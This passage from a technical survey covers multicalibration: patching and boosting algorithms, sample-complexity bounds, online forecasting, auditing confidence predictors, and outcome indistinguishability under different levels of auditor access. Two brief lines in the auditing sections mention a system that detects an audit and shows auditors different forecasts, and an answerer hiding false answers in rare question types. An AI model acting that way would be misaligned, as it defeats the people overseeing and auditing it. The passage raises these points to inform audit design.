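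Multicalibration needs repeated rounds of correction because each round changes the forecasts. Tax and colleagues use gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each trained on the errors left by the ones before it. They include the current forecast as an extra feature, so a tree can split the cases both by language and by whether the forecast is above 85%. Each end point of a tree, or leaf, can then be a group within a range of forecasts, which is what a patch requires. The corrected forecasts define new level sets that were not available when the trees were trained, so the method trains another set of trees with the new forecasts as the feature, and so on. When a round leaves the forecasts unchanged, they are calibrated on every group that the trees can represent.

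*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) proves that the smallest change between successive forecasts over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if each round comes close to the best available combination of trees. Reducing that change tenfold can therefore take a hundred times as many rounds.

### What goes wrong with real data

The proof assumes that r is the true frequency, but a real algorithm has only an estimate from a sample. One sample could serve for a great many checks chosen in advance, but here each patch affects which sets the algorithm checks next. The set "Spanish questions with a forecast of 60%" exists only because of earlier patches, which partly responded to chance patterns in the same sample. The errors can therefore look repaired on the sample but remain in new cases.

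Drawing new data for every patch would solve the problem but require a lot of data. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* instead puts a filter between the algorithm and the data. The algorithm submits its current forecast for a set of cases, and the filter returns either "close enough" or a noisy estimate of the frequency. The noise limits how much any single case can influence the results, a property called *differential privacy*. Most results are "close enough", which reveals very little about the sample, and the bound on patches also limits the number of noisy estimates. This method needs less data, though still a considerable amount.

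A simpler precaution is to set some data aside and stop patching when the Brier score on it no longer falls. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* includes this among several remedies, and its experiments suggest that some such remedy is necessary. On all six question-answering benchmarks, the plain patching algorithm ended with a worse Brier score than ordinary calibration that ignored groups. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, the average scores were 0.252 for plain patching, 0.230 for ordinary calibration and 0.225 for patching with the remedies. The theorem that patching does not reduce accuracy applies to true frequencies, so accuracy can still fall when the frequencies are estimated.

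Setting data aside for patching leaves less for training the original predictor. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark tests in which training a model and calibrating it in the ordinary way gave better multicalibration than reserving part of the data for a separate patching step.

Rounding causes a second difficulty. Patches introduce new forecast values, and without rounding the level sets could become so numerous that each contained only a few cases. Rounding to a grid prevents this but moves forecasts away from the frequencies that the algorithm has just computed. With a grid spacing of α, each rounding can raise the Brier score by up to α²/4, so a patch must lower the score by more than that to be worthwhile. A finer grid reduces this loss but needs more data. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* describes repeated rounding as one reason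 useful patching methods are hard to create.

Some sets are too small to estimate. The 2017 algorithm skips any level set that contains less than a fraction αλ of its group, where λ is the grid spacing. There are at most 1/λ level sets, so the skipped ones together contain at most a fraction α of the group. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* instead patches all group members whose forecasts are at most v, or at least v, which makes the sets larger. It also stops if the most valuable patch is too small.

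But counting the cases in a leaf isn't always enough. Suppose a leaf has 100 cases, each with a correct forecast of 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them has outcome 1, in which case the tree would lower the forecast towards zero. Tax and colleagues therefore require a minimum value of f(x)·(1 − f(x)) summed over the cases in each leaf. The sum is about 1 for these 100 cases, but would be 25 if their forecasts were 50%.

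### When extra groups help

Adding groups does not always bring the forecasts closer to the truth, even though only the true probabilities pass when every case is its own group. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) show this in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They study the *greedy* version of the algorithm, which always makes the patch with the largest gain. Extra groups can lower its final Brier score only if they reveal errors that the existing groups miss. Either an extra group must offer a larger gain than any existing group at some step, or the predictor obtained from the existing groups must still fail on an extra group. Otherwise, the algorithm makes the same patches in the same order and ends with the same predictor.

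A group's usefulness therefore depends on which other groups are in the family. On the thousand questions, using the two languages alone leaves the forecast unchanged, because the constant forecast is already calibrated in both. Adding the languages to a family that contains the two subjects lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16.

Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common cases. The tolerance of 0.2 again applies to the sum of m·b² over a group's stated values.

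| | True probability | Forecast at the start | After patching with groups {1, 3} and {2} | After adding group {1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Case 2 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Case 3 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Brier score | | 0.497 | 0.227 | 0.013 |

Cases 1 and 3 have the same forecast and belong to the same group. The forecast is 80 points too low for case 1 and 20 points too high for case 3, so on average it is 30 points too low. The gain from a patch would be 2/3 × 0.30² = 0.06, which is within the tolerance, so the algorithm doesn't change the forecast for either case. The new group contains only case 1, where the gain is 1/3 × 0.80² = 0.21, just enough to trigger a patch. The tolerance is very loose, but a stricter one wouldn't remove the problem. With zero tolerance, the algorithm would still forecast 50% for both cases if it used the original groups,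 but it would forecast all three cases exactly if it used the enlarged family.

Adding a group can improve the final forecasts only if it reveals a new error, but revealing one doesn't guarantee an improvement. In another of their examples, the true probabilities are 100%, 0% and 60%, and the forecasts are 20%, 80% and 20%. With {1, 2} as the only group, the algorithm corrects the first two cases and ends with a Brier score of 0.13. When the group of all three cases is added, the largest gain comes from patching cases 1 and 3 together, which raises both to 80%, the same forecast as case 2. All three cases now share one level set, where their errors cancel enough to satisfy the tolerance. The algorithm therefore stops with a forecast of 80% for every case and a worse Brier score of 0.32.

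Each patch lowered the Brier score, but choosing patches greedily led to a worse final predictor. Anyone who adds groups, for example based on whether an answerer's written reasoning wavers between two answers, therefore has to check on separate data that the new groups help.

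## How much data multicalibration needs

Every correction to a predictor uses frequencies estimated from labelled cases, so the number of labelled cases limits how small the multicalibration error can get. The number needed to reach a given error is the *sample complexity*. A learner receives the family of groups and n randomly drawn cases with their outcomes. Whatever the true probabilities are, it must have at least a 2/3 chance of producing a predictor whose multicalibration error on new cases is at most ε. The error here is the share-weighted sum over stated values, as defined earlier, for the group where that sum is largest.

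*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* settled in 2026 how the number of cases needed grows as ε shrinks. Up to logarithmic factors, multicalibration needs about ε⁻³ cases, compared with about ε⁻² for average calibration.

Average calibration requires little data because a constant predictor can achieve it. The learner estimates the base rate and predicts that rate for every case. An estimate from n cases has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), so about 1/ε² cases are enough to reduce the error to ε.

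| Tolerance ε | Average calibration, ε⁻² | Multicalibration, ε⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how fast the data requirements grow, not how large they are. The paper's lower bound is a constant times ε⁻³/(log(1/ε))³. At ε = 0.01, the denominator is about 98, which cancels almost all of the hundredfold gap between the two columns. The theorem therefore guarantees a large gap only for much smaller tolerances.

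### From ε⁻⁷ to ε⁻³

The first algorithms needed far more data. The paper converts their guarantees to a common error measure.

| Method | Growth | Cases at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patching algorithm (2018) | ε⁻⁷ | 100 trillion |
| First sequential methods (2022) | ε⁻⁴ | 100 million |
| Improved sequential methods (2025) | ε⁻³ | 1 million |

The first row is slightly unfavorable to the original algorithm. That algorithm's guarantee covers only groups above a minimum share of the population, and the conversion lets that share shrink along with ε. If the share stays fixed, the amount of data needed grows as ε⁻⁵·⁵.

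The requirement fell from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³ through a better way of counting errors. Suppose the predictor uses 1/ε evenly spaced values, so the rounding error is at most about ε. The 2022 analysis applies the same error limit to every value, however many cases receive it. To keep the total below ε, the error at each value must be below ε², and estimating an average that precisely takes about ε⁻⁴ cases. In the 2025 methods, the error at a value depends on how many cases receive it, so rarely used values contribute little. If a million cases are spread evenly over 100 values, each value gets 10,000 cases and its observed frequency is off by about half a percentage point. The weighted total error is also about half a percentage point.

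Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give a result that shows where the third factor of 1/ε comes from. A predictor can achieve outcome indistinguishability against a finite list of A tests with about log(A)/ε² cases. Multicalibration amounts to passing a very long list of tests. A sum of absolute errors equals the largest total one can get by putting a plus or minus sign on each error, so each group needs one test for every pattern of signs. With 1/ε values there are 2^(1/ε) patterns, and the logarithm of the number of tests is about 1/ε + log|G|, where |G| is the number of groups. The cost is therefore about

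1/ε³ + log|G|/ε².

The number of groups hardly matters here. At ε = 0.01, the first term is a million, and going from a thousand groups to a million raises the second term only from 69,000 to 138,000.

Dwork and colleagues' earlier bound for outcome indistinguishability grew as ε⁻⁴ times the logarithm of the number of tests. In *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) extended the theory to infinite classes of tests that read only the case and its outcome. They replaced the logarithm with the class's *fat-shattering dimension*, roughly the largest number of cases that the tests can separate in every possible way by a clear margin. They also point out that a narrow class of tests can require less data. A self-driving car's obstacle detector may never see enough examples to assess every leaf and plastic bag correctly,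 but it could see enough to pass tests about large obstructions.

Until Noarov and Roth's paper, only *randomised* predictors were known to reach ε⁻³. Such a predictor draws its forecast at random, so two people asking an answerer the same question could see different confidence for the same answer. Fixing the random draws in advance can break calibration. Suppose there are two equally common questions, one always answered wrongly and the other always correctly. On the first, the predictor states 1/3 two times out of three and 2/3 otherwise. On the second, it does the reverse. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but if each question permanently gets one of those two values, the ECE is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth estimate the true probability of each repeated case and restrict the random forecast to values near the estimate. The more often a case appears, the less its forecast varies,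 so fixing the draws does little harm.

### A message hidden in the probabilities

No algorithm can achieve multicalibration error ε with fewer than ε⁻³ samples on every family of groups, up to logarithmic factors. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves this by encoding a message in the true probabilities and showing that the message can be recovered from any sufficiently multicalibrated predictor.

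1. **The staircase.** There are m equally common types of case, with m roughly 1/ε. The types come in pairs, and the true probability climbs from pair to pair. The first type in each pair has a known probability. The second has either the same probability or a slightly higher one, by an amount of order 1/m. Each of these choices is one bit of the message. The proof uses a large set of possible messages, any two of which differ in at least an eighth of their bits.
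2. **The groups.** Suppose the predictor gives several types the same value. Because the staircase never goes down, that value is too high for the types below some point and too low for the types above it. A family that could separate the types at every such point would stop these errors from cancelling. That would seem to take about m groups, but a number of order log⁴(m) is enough, because weighted combinations of them approximate every split. The construction breaks the first 13 types, say, into blocks of 8, 4 and 1, and marks each block with its own pattern of group memberships. A multicalibration error of ε then keeps the forecasts within about ε·log(m) of the true probabilities on average.
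3. **Decoding.** Any two staircases differ by an average of order 1/m. If the forecasts are much closer than that to the true staircase, it is the nearest one, and its steps spell out the message.
4. **Counting.** The message contains about m bits of information. Since the possible probabilities for each type differ only by about 1/m, one outcome reveals at most about 1/m² bits. A standard result called Fano's inequality then implies that decoding takes about m³ cases.

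Telling a probability of 50% from one of 51% takes about 10,000 outcomes, so doing this for each of 100 types takes roughly a million.

The thousand questions worked the same way on a small scale, since the subject and language groups together forced the predictor to give the true rate for every cell. The staircase is also a fairly ordinary example, in which the cases differ in one ordered feature and the probability rises with it. But the groups are chosen to be as difficult as possible for the predictor. With an ordinary list of subjects, a predictor may be able to treat many types as one and so need less data.

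### A few groups or many

The lower bound requires a family of groups that grows as ε shrinks. A fixed number k of groups divides the cases into at most 2^k cells, one for each combination of memberships. The learner can estimate the frequency in each cell and use it as the prediction, which takes about 2^k/ε² cases.

The two subjects and two languages make four cells, so a tolerance of 0.01 would require about 40,000 graded answers. Ten groups that overlap in every possible way make 1,024 cells and would require about 10 million answers, ten times as many as the general method. Ignoring constants, the cell method needs fewer answers than the general method when 2^k is below 1/ε, which at this tolerance means up to six groups.

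The exponent is therefore 2 for any fixed number of groups and rises to 3 once the number of groups grows as fast as log⁴(1/ε). It stays at 3 even if that number grows as a power of 1/ε. The exact number of samples needed when the number of groups grows more slowly than log⁴(1/ε) is still an open question.

Calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines average calibration with correct group averages, lies between the two. In November 2026 Lu and colleagues showed that it needs about log|G|/ε² + ε⁻²·⁵ cases for randomised predictors. At ε = 0.01, the second term is 100,000, compared with a million for multicalibration. Randomised predictors need fewer cases because they can round at random. If 40% and 50% are neighbouring allowed predictions, a score of 43% becomes 40% with probability 0.7 and 50% with probability 0.3, which preserves the average. Some of the cases rounded to 50% had lower scores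 and some had higher ones, and with well-placed values these errors nearly cancel. Ten values are then enough, where multicalibration would use a hundred. A deterministic predictor can't fully reproduce this effect and needs about ε⁻⁸ᐟ³ cases, or 215,000, when the number of groups is moderate.

### Forecasting one round at a time

These bounds assume that all cases come from one fixed population. In the sequential version, a forecaster makes T forecasts one at a time and sees each outcome before making the next forecast, while an adversary chooses the outcomes. A cumulative error of T^(2/3) means an average error of T^(−1/3) per round, which falls to ε after ε⁻³ rounds.

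Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can achieve a cumulative average-calibration error of order T^(2/3). Dagan and colleagues first lowered the exponent in 2025, by a tiny amount, and showed that no forecaster can guarantee an error below about T^0.544. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) notes that their proof doesn't specify the size of the improvement and asks how far the exponent can fall. Zhang's *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives a computationally efficient forecaster with an exponent also below 2/3.

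Online multicalibration can't match the error rates possible for average calibration when group membership may depend on the forecast. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no forecaster can then guarantee an error below order T^(2/3) over T rounds, even with three groups that don't overlap. In the proof's example, the forecaster learns the true probability before each round. The true probabilities cycle through about T^(1/3) values between 25% and 75%. The three groups contain the rounds where the forecast is clearly above the true probability, clearly below it, or close to it.

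Even a forecaster who honestly reports the true probabilities has a large calibration error, because outcomes are random. Over a million rounds with 100 probabilities, each probability comes up 10,000 times, and the number of 1s typically misses its expected value by about 40. The misses add up to about 4,000. A forecaster who cares only about average calibration can reduce this total by shading forecasts away from the true probabilities so that new errors cancel old ones. The three groups prevent this because the errors from clear overstatements and clear understatements build up in separate groups. The forecaster therefore has to choose between the errors caused by shading and the random error that comes with honest forecasts.

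If membership depends only on the case, a fixed number of groups again doesn't change the exponent, because one can run a separate forecaster for each combination of groups. This doesn't work when membership depends on the forecast, because the forecast would have to be made before the forecaster could be chosen. With groups based only on the case, the T^(2/3) bound applies again, up to logarithmic factors, once there are about log³(T) groups. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that easier sequences allow smaller errors, and its hard examples reach the worst case only when the number of different probabilities is close to T^(1/3).

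Multicalibration thus has the same exponent whether the cases arrive at random or an adversary picks them. Average calibration needs more cases against an adversary, because ε⁻² cases would correspond to a cumulative error of √T, which the T^0.544 lower bound rules out.

### Variances, quantiles and families too large to list

Some forecasts describe more than a probability. A hospital may want to predict a patient's average length of stay, its variance, and its skewness, which reflects the chance of a very long stay. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that multicalibration for k such linked properties requires about ε^(−(k+2)) cases when k is at least 2. A quantile together with the average loss beyond it requires about ε⁻⁴ cases, or 100 million at ε = 0.01, while mean, variance and skewness together require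 about ε⁻⁵, or 10 billion. The proof of the lower bound again uses a hidden message, now on a k-dimensional grid with about (1/ε)^k points, each of which takes about ε⁻² cases to read.

Predicting fewer properties isn't always an option. Suppose one patient always stays in the hospital for one day and another always stays for two. Each patient's length of stay has a variance of zero, but the two together have a variance of 1/4, so a predictor of the variance alone can't be calibrated both for each patient and for the pair. Predicting the mean as well puts the two patients in different level sets.

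The ε⁻³ methods also go through the groups one by one, which is impossible if the family contains every small decision tree. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, instead uses an *optimisation oracle*, a routine that takes weighted cases and returns the rule in the family that fits them best. The family's *VC dimension*, d, is the largest number of cases that its rules can split in every possible way. The new method needs about d/ε³ cases, while a learner that can go through the groups one by one needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the new method needs about 10 billion cases and the other learner about 100 million. When d is at least about 1/ε but no more than a fixed power of 1/ε, no method that makes a reasonable number of calls to the oracle can manage with far fewer cases than the new one.

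### Auditing an answerer

Auditing a predictor is easier than developing one, because the predictor already exists and only its error is unknown. Okoroafor shows that about (d + m)/ε² cases are enough to estimate the multicalibration error of a predictor that outputs m different values. A list of 1,000 question types has a VC dimension d of at most about 10. At ε = 0.01, auditing an answerer that uses ten confidence levels would therefore take about 200,000 graded answers, and auditing one that uses a hundred levels would take about 1.1 million, again ignoring constants. Rounding confidence to ten levels reduces the number of graded answers needed but, like any binning, can hide errors.

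Estimating a predictor's multicalibration error can also be computationally hard. For some families that one can search quickly with an oracle, even rough estimation is NP-hard, although training a multicalibrated predictor is feasible. An auditor with an explicit list of question types avoids this difficulty by calculating the error for each type in turn.

With little data, even a perfect answerer looks miscalibrated. If it spreads 1,000 answers evenly over ten levels from 5% to 95%, its measured ECE will be about 3 points on average, by chance. Checking many types makes this worse, because the auditor looks for the largest error.

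The small number of graded answers needed for extra groups is also misleading for rare question types, because it applies to the share-weighted error, which rare types barely affect. An answerer could therefore hide false answers in them. To check 1,000 rare types separately, the auditor needs graded answers for each one. Estimating the accuracy within a type with a standard deviation of 5 points takes up to 100 graded answers, or 100,000 for all the types. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 point takes up to 2,500 per type, or 2.5 million in total. Choosing questions by type helps, because in ordinary traffic a type that makes up one question in 10,000 would supply 100 answers only after about a million questions.

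At 100 answers per type, the worst of 1,000 types will probably look at least 15 points off by chance alone. The auditor can use the noise-scaled measure of Guy and colleagues to choose which types to check first, then grade new answers for those types only. For ten types, 400 new answers each would require 4,000 grades and reduce the standard deviation to 2.5 points.

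## Outcome indistinguishability and its four levels of access

An auditor can check an answerer's probabilities by comparing, for each type of question, the number of right answers with the number expected from those probabilities. Outcome indistinguishability extends that comparison to any test from a chosen class. Dwork and colleagues illustrate it with a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives a past patient's file, which ends with either the real outcome or a simulated one. If the program gave the patient an 80% chance, the simulation records survival with probability 80%. If the board can't tell which kind of file it has, none of the tests it can run contradicts the program's probabilities.

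### Real and simulated outcomes

Let x be a randomly drawn case, y its real outcome, and y′ a simulated outcome that is 1 with probability f(x). A *distinguisher* A, or test for short, reads a case and an outcome and either accepts or rejects. Its *advantage* is

|P(A accepts (x, y)) − P(A accepts (x, y′))|.

The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if no test in the class has an advantage above the tolerance ε. Only the size of the difference between a test's two acceptance rates counts, so a test that accepts only wrong answers is as useful as one that accepts only right answers. Researchers have since adapted the definition to sequential forecasts and to debates between AI systems.

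Outcome indistinguishability comes from the theory of pseudorandomness. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a long one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string, so a mostly deterministic process can replace a random one. Outcome indistinguishability does the reverse, using a simple random model in place of a world that may follow complicated deterministic laws. Suppose half of all cases are certain to have outcome 1 and the other half outcome 0, but no efficient procedure can identify which cases are which. A predictor that always predicts 50% is off by 50 points on every case, yet it passes every efficient test. Dwork and colleagues see this as both good and bad news, because one can build models that withstand very powerful scrutiny, but such a model can still be wrong.

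Dwork and colleagues show that it would be too strict to require that no test can tell the forecasts from the true probabilities when given either one with the real outcome. One such test accepts with probability 1 − |y − p|, where y is the outcome and p is the probability it is given. If every outcome is certain in advance, the true probability always equals the outcome, so the test always accepts it. The test accepts the forecasts less often, by exactly their average distance from the true probabilities, so only a nearly perfect predictor could pass.

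Outcome indistinguishability can be a weaker or stronger standard, depending on how much the test may learn about the predictor. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access.

| Level | What the test receives | Predictor size that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The case and an outcome | s/ε² |
| Sample access | Also the forecast for that case | s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Forecasts for up to q cases of its choice | s·q^(1/ε²) |
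| Code access | The predictor's full code | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

Here s is the size of the largest test, measured in logic gates, and d is the number of bits that describe a case. The table omits constants, including those in the exponents. In the last row, the size of the tests can grow as a fixed power of the code's length. None of the sizes depends on how complicated the true probabilities are. Oded Goldreich points out in a comment on the paper that the first level is a special case of standard computational indistinguishability, whereas the others give the test extra information about one of the two things it compares.

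### No access and multiaccuracy

At the first level, a test can check how often the outcome is 1 in any group it can recognise. Write A(x, y) = 1 if the test accepts and 0 if it rejects. Since y is either 0 or 1,

A(x, y) = A(x, 0) + y·w(x), where w(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0).

The first term is the same for real and simulated outcomes, so it drops out of the comparison. The simulated outcome averages f(x), which leaves

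advantage = |E[w(x)·(y − f(x))]|.

This is the multiaccuracy error with the weight w in place of the group g. The weight is 1 on cases where the test accepts only outcome 1, −1 where it accepts only outcome 0, and 0 where it accepts both outcomes or neither.

Each group defines a test that accepts when the case belongs to the group and the outcome is 1. For this test, w = g, and the advantage equals the group's multiaccuracy error. For the answerer that always states 70%, the test for right answers to medical questions accepts 450 of the 1,000 real outcomes and an average of 350 simulated ones. Its advantage is therefore 0.10, the same as the multiaccuracy error on medicine.

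Each test defines two groups, the cases where it accepts outcome 1 and the cases where it accepts outcome 0. The weight w is the difference between the groups' indicator functions, so the test's advantage is at most the sum of the two groups' errors, and multiaccuracy with tolerance ε/2 is enough to pass. The groups are no harder to compute than the test. Dwork and colleagues define multiaccuracy by the error inside each group, without weighting it by the group's share of cases, so their tests need a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the smallest group.

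### Sample access and multicalibration

When the test also receives the forecast, it can weight each level set differently. Multicalibration adds up a group's absolute errors at each stated value. A test can match this sum by accepting right answers at values where the forecast is too low and wrong answers at values where it is too high. Every error then counts as positive, so the test's advantage equals the group's multicalibration error. If the class contains a test for every group and every such pattern of choices, passing all of them is equivalent to multicalibration with the same tolerance.

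In the other direction, a test may also use a different group at each value, such as English questions at 90% and Spanish questions at 50%. By the same argument as before, strict multicalibration with tolerance ε/2 covers these tests, because it takes the worst group separately at each value. Dwork and colleagues limit the error in each level set separately and need a tolerance of ε/4.

The subject predictor, which gives 90% on medicine and 50% on law, shows what a test gains from access to the forecast. The predictor fails the following test, which can use a question's language but not its subject.

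| Questions | Forecast | The test accepts | Real outcomes accepted | Simulated outcomes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English medicine | 90% | Right answers | 250 | 225 |
| English law | 50% | Wrong answers | 150 | 125 |
| Spanish | 90% or 50% | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 400 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 |

The advantage is 0.05, the multicalibration error of the subject predictor on the two languages. Without the forecast, a test that reads only the language has no advantage, because 350 English answers are right in reality and an average of 350 are right in simulation. A test that could read the subject could compute the forecast itself, so sample access helps only tests that can't compute the forecast.

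Whether a predictor passes depends on what the description of each case contains. If the description gives only the subject, the subject predictor passes every test at every level, since its forecasts are the true rates for cases described that way. Adding the language to the description makes the test in the table possible. Dwork and colleagues suggest then continuing to correct the same predictor against the enlarged class of tests. The total number of corrections stays bounded because each one brings the forecasts closer to the truth.

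### Tests built from decisions

Some sample-access tests have a direct practical meaning. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) builds them from the losses people suffer when they act on forecasts. Recall the person who does best to carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. A rival might carry one only when the sky is dark. The test, which now returns a number instead of accepting or rejecting, computes

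rival's loss − loss from acting on the forecast.

On simulated days, the forecast is the true chance of rain, so no rule has a lower average loss than acting on the forecast. The rival's loss minus the loss from acting on the forecast is therefore at least zero on average. If the average difference on real days is within ε of the simulated one, the rival's average loss on real days is at most ε lower than the loss from acting on the forecast. One predictor can give this guarantee for many people with different losses and many rival rules at once.

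The two terms can also be checked separately. The rival's loss depends on the case and the outcome, so multiaccuracy for a suitable family is enough. The other loss depends on the forecast and the outcome, so average calibration is enough. The guarantee therefore needs only these two conditions together, which is calibrated multiaccuracy.

### Oracle access and code access

With oracle access, the medical board can query the program about patients who aren't in the files, such as to see how the forecast changes for someone similar. This gives the board extra power only if it chooses queries after seeing the case. Suppose the board makes all its queries beforehand, keeps t bits of notes, and then receives a file with its forecast. Each of the 2^t possible sets of notes can be built into a sample-access test. A predictor that passes all of these tests also passes the board's test.

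With code access, a test can search the program for parts that treat some cases specially and check the outcomes in those cases. The predictor fails only if real and simulated outcomes differ, so odd code alone is not enough.

Dwork and colleagues construct predictors for all four levels with one algorithm, similar to the patching algorithm for multicalibration. It starts by forecasting 50% for every case. If some test has an advantage above ε, the algorithm adds a multiple of that test's weight w(x) to the forecasts and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. Writing Δ for the difference between the real and simulated acceptance rates, the multiple is Δ/2. Each correction lowers the average squared distance from the true probabilities by at least

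Δ² − Δ²/4 = ¾Δ² > ¾ε².

That distance starts at no more than 1/4, so there are at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 for ε = 0.1. The tests can query the predictor while it is still under construction because each round runs them on the current version.

The number of corrections is the same at every level, but the size of the predictor differs. At the first two levels, each correction adds little more than two copies of a test. At the third level, a test that makes q queries needs a working copy of the current predictor for each query, so each correction can multiply the predictor's size by 2q + 1. With ten queries, the factor is 21, and 33 corrections could make the predictor more than 10^43 times larger. Code access can increase the size even more, because the tests may grow with the code they read. If the tests' size grows more slowly than the code's length, the predictor's size needs to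 be only a fixed power of 1/ε.

A predictor built from tests is normally larger than the tests it passes, but the construction for code access can, surprisingly, yield one that is much smaller. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that for any yes/no function of n bits, there is a predictor of some size S that passes all tests of size up to S^100, with a tolerance of 0.1. The argument uses a sequence of sizes, each a large power of the one before. If a predictor of one size fails a test of the next size, building in that test brings the forecasts closer to the truth. This can happen only a limited number of times, so at some size the predictor must pass. That size depends on the function, so the result doesn't contradict earlier proofs that such predictors can't exist at every size. The guaranteed upper limit on S is n^(10^300), so the result shows that the predictor exists but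 doesn't give a practical way to build it.

### Why queries can make passing hard

Dwork and colleagues also show that the exponential growth under oracle access is partly unavoidable, assuming that counting cliques is hard. A *k-clique* is a set of k points in a network that are all linked to each other. The assumption is that any randomised algorithm for counting the k-cliques among n points takes time that grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k. An algorithm whose running time had a much smaller power would refute #ETH, a conjecture about the time needed for certain counting problems.

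In the hard example, each case is a network with a label k, and the outcome is a single bit derived from its number of k-cliques. That number can be computed from smaller cliques. Every k-clique that contains a given point consists of that point and a (k−1)-clique among its neighbours, so adding up the (k−1)-cliques among each point's neighbours counts every k-clique k times. For example, if k is 3 and four points are all linked, each point has three neighbours with three links between them. The sum is 12, and dividing by 3 gives four triangles.

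The test for label k queries the predictor for the number of (k−1)-cliques among each point's neighbours, adds up the results, and uses the sum to check the outcome. If the predictor is right about (k−1)-cliques, the test can tell the right outcome for k-cliques from the wrong one, so the predictor must be right about those too. Starting from an easy problem, this forces the predictor to solve harder and harder ones. Each test takes only about n³ time, but the predictor needs the full time for counting the largest cliques.

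A predictor can pass even if it is wrong on a few networks, and a test might query those. The tests therefore use a known method to compute the count in any network from the counts in several random ones, and take a majority vote over repeated runs. With m different labels, the result holds for a tolerance of 1/(100m). The predictor's running time must therefore grow as n to a power proportional to 1/ε, while the construction gives a power proportional to 1/ε². At the sample-access level, a predictor of size about s/ε² always exists, even for these networks.

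A second version of the result assumes only that some problem solvable with a modest amount of memory has no fast randomised algorithm (BPP ≠ PSPACE). This assumption is milder, but the result is also weaker, because the tolerance must shrink as the cases get longer and computing the real outcomes may take exponential time.

### Do auditors need to query the predictor?

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the algorithms they audit, not only see past predictions. They have in mind risk scores like those American courts use, and they describe their theorem as the first scientific grounds for requiring this access.

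The theorem shows that, for a fixed amount of computing power, some predictors pass every sample-access test but fail a test that makes queries. But the proof relies on cases whose answers build on one another in a very particular way, and it gives no reason to think that data on reoffending or cancer survival have that structure. The argument seems more relevant to an answerer, because a hard mathematical question often breaks down into easier ones, whose answers an auditor could use to check the answer to the hard one.

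In another way, queries are more useful than the theorem implies. Formally, queries made before seeing the case add nothing, because a longer list of sample-access tests can replace them. But replacing 20 bits of notes from those queries takes about a million tests. An auditor who can make queries knows which of these tests to run. Without queries, the auditor may have to try them all. The definition depends only on whether a successful test exists, not on how an auditor would find it.

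Queries also have limits that more computing power wouldn't remove. They return forecasts, not outcomes, so an auditor still needs records of what happened. The theorem also assumes the predictor is a fixed rule, so it doesn't cover a system that detects an audit and gives the auditor different forecasts from everyone else. Auditors would need a way to check that they are querying the system people actually use.

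Demanding query access is therefore reasonable, but mostly for practical reasons that the theorem doesn't address. The theorem gives even less support for demanding the code. Its hardness result also applies to code access, since an auditor with the code can run it, but the result doesn't show that reading the code reveals more than queries do.

### Outcomes other than yes and no

For a binary outcome, a single probability determines how to simulate it. For a length of hospital stay, a forecast of the average leaves many possible distributions. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bernoulli*, define several versions of the standard that deal with this in different ways:

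- **Generative.** The model gives a complete distribution for each case, and simulated outcomes come from it. A learning algorithm repeatedly finds a successful test and raises or lowers the probability of the outcomes that the test accepts.
- **Parametric.** The model gives only the parameters of a standard distribution, such as the mean and variance of a bell curve. If real outcomes don't follow such a curve, some test may succeed whatever the parameters.
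- **Existential.** The predictor gives only some statistics, and passes if at least one way of simulating outcomes with those statistics passes every test.
- **Oblivious.** The predictor again gives only statistics, but each test's acceptance rate may depend on the outcome distribution only through those statistics. This is weaker than the existential version, because each test may have a different simulation that passes it.

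The oblivious version is equivalent to multicalibration if the statistic for a group is always the average of its members' statistics. This is true of means but not of variances, as we saw with the two patients with fixed stays of one and two days. Among patients with the same mean, the group's variance is the average of the individual variances, so the equivalence holds again if the predictor also forecasts the mean.

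Without the predicted mean, even the existential version constrains variances only weakly. A predictor can claim a variance of zero for every patient and still pass. The simulation then gives each patient one fixed length of stay, chosen so that short and long stays occur in the right proportions across patients. A limited test can't distinguish these fixed values from real randomness.

The number of level sets also grows with the number of possible outcomes. With L outcomes, a forecast consists of L − 1 separate probabilities, and the number of level sets can grow as (1/ε)^(L−1). For ε = 0.1, that is about 10 level sets for two outcomes and 1,000 for four. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) improves earlier bounds on how the size of a multicalibrated predictor grows with L.

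### Uses in complexity theory

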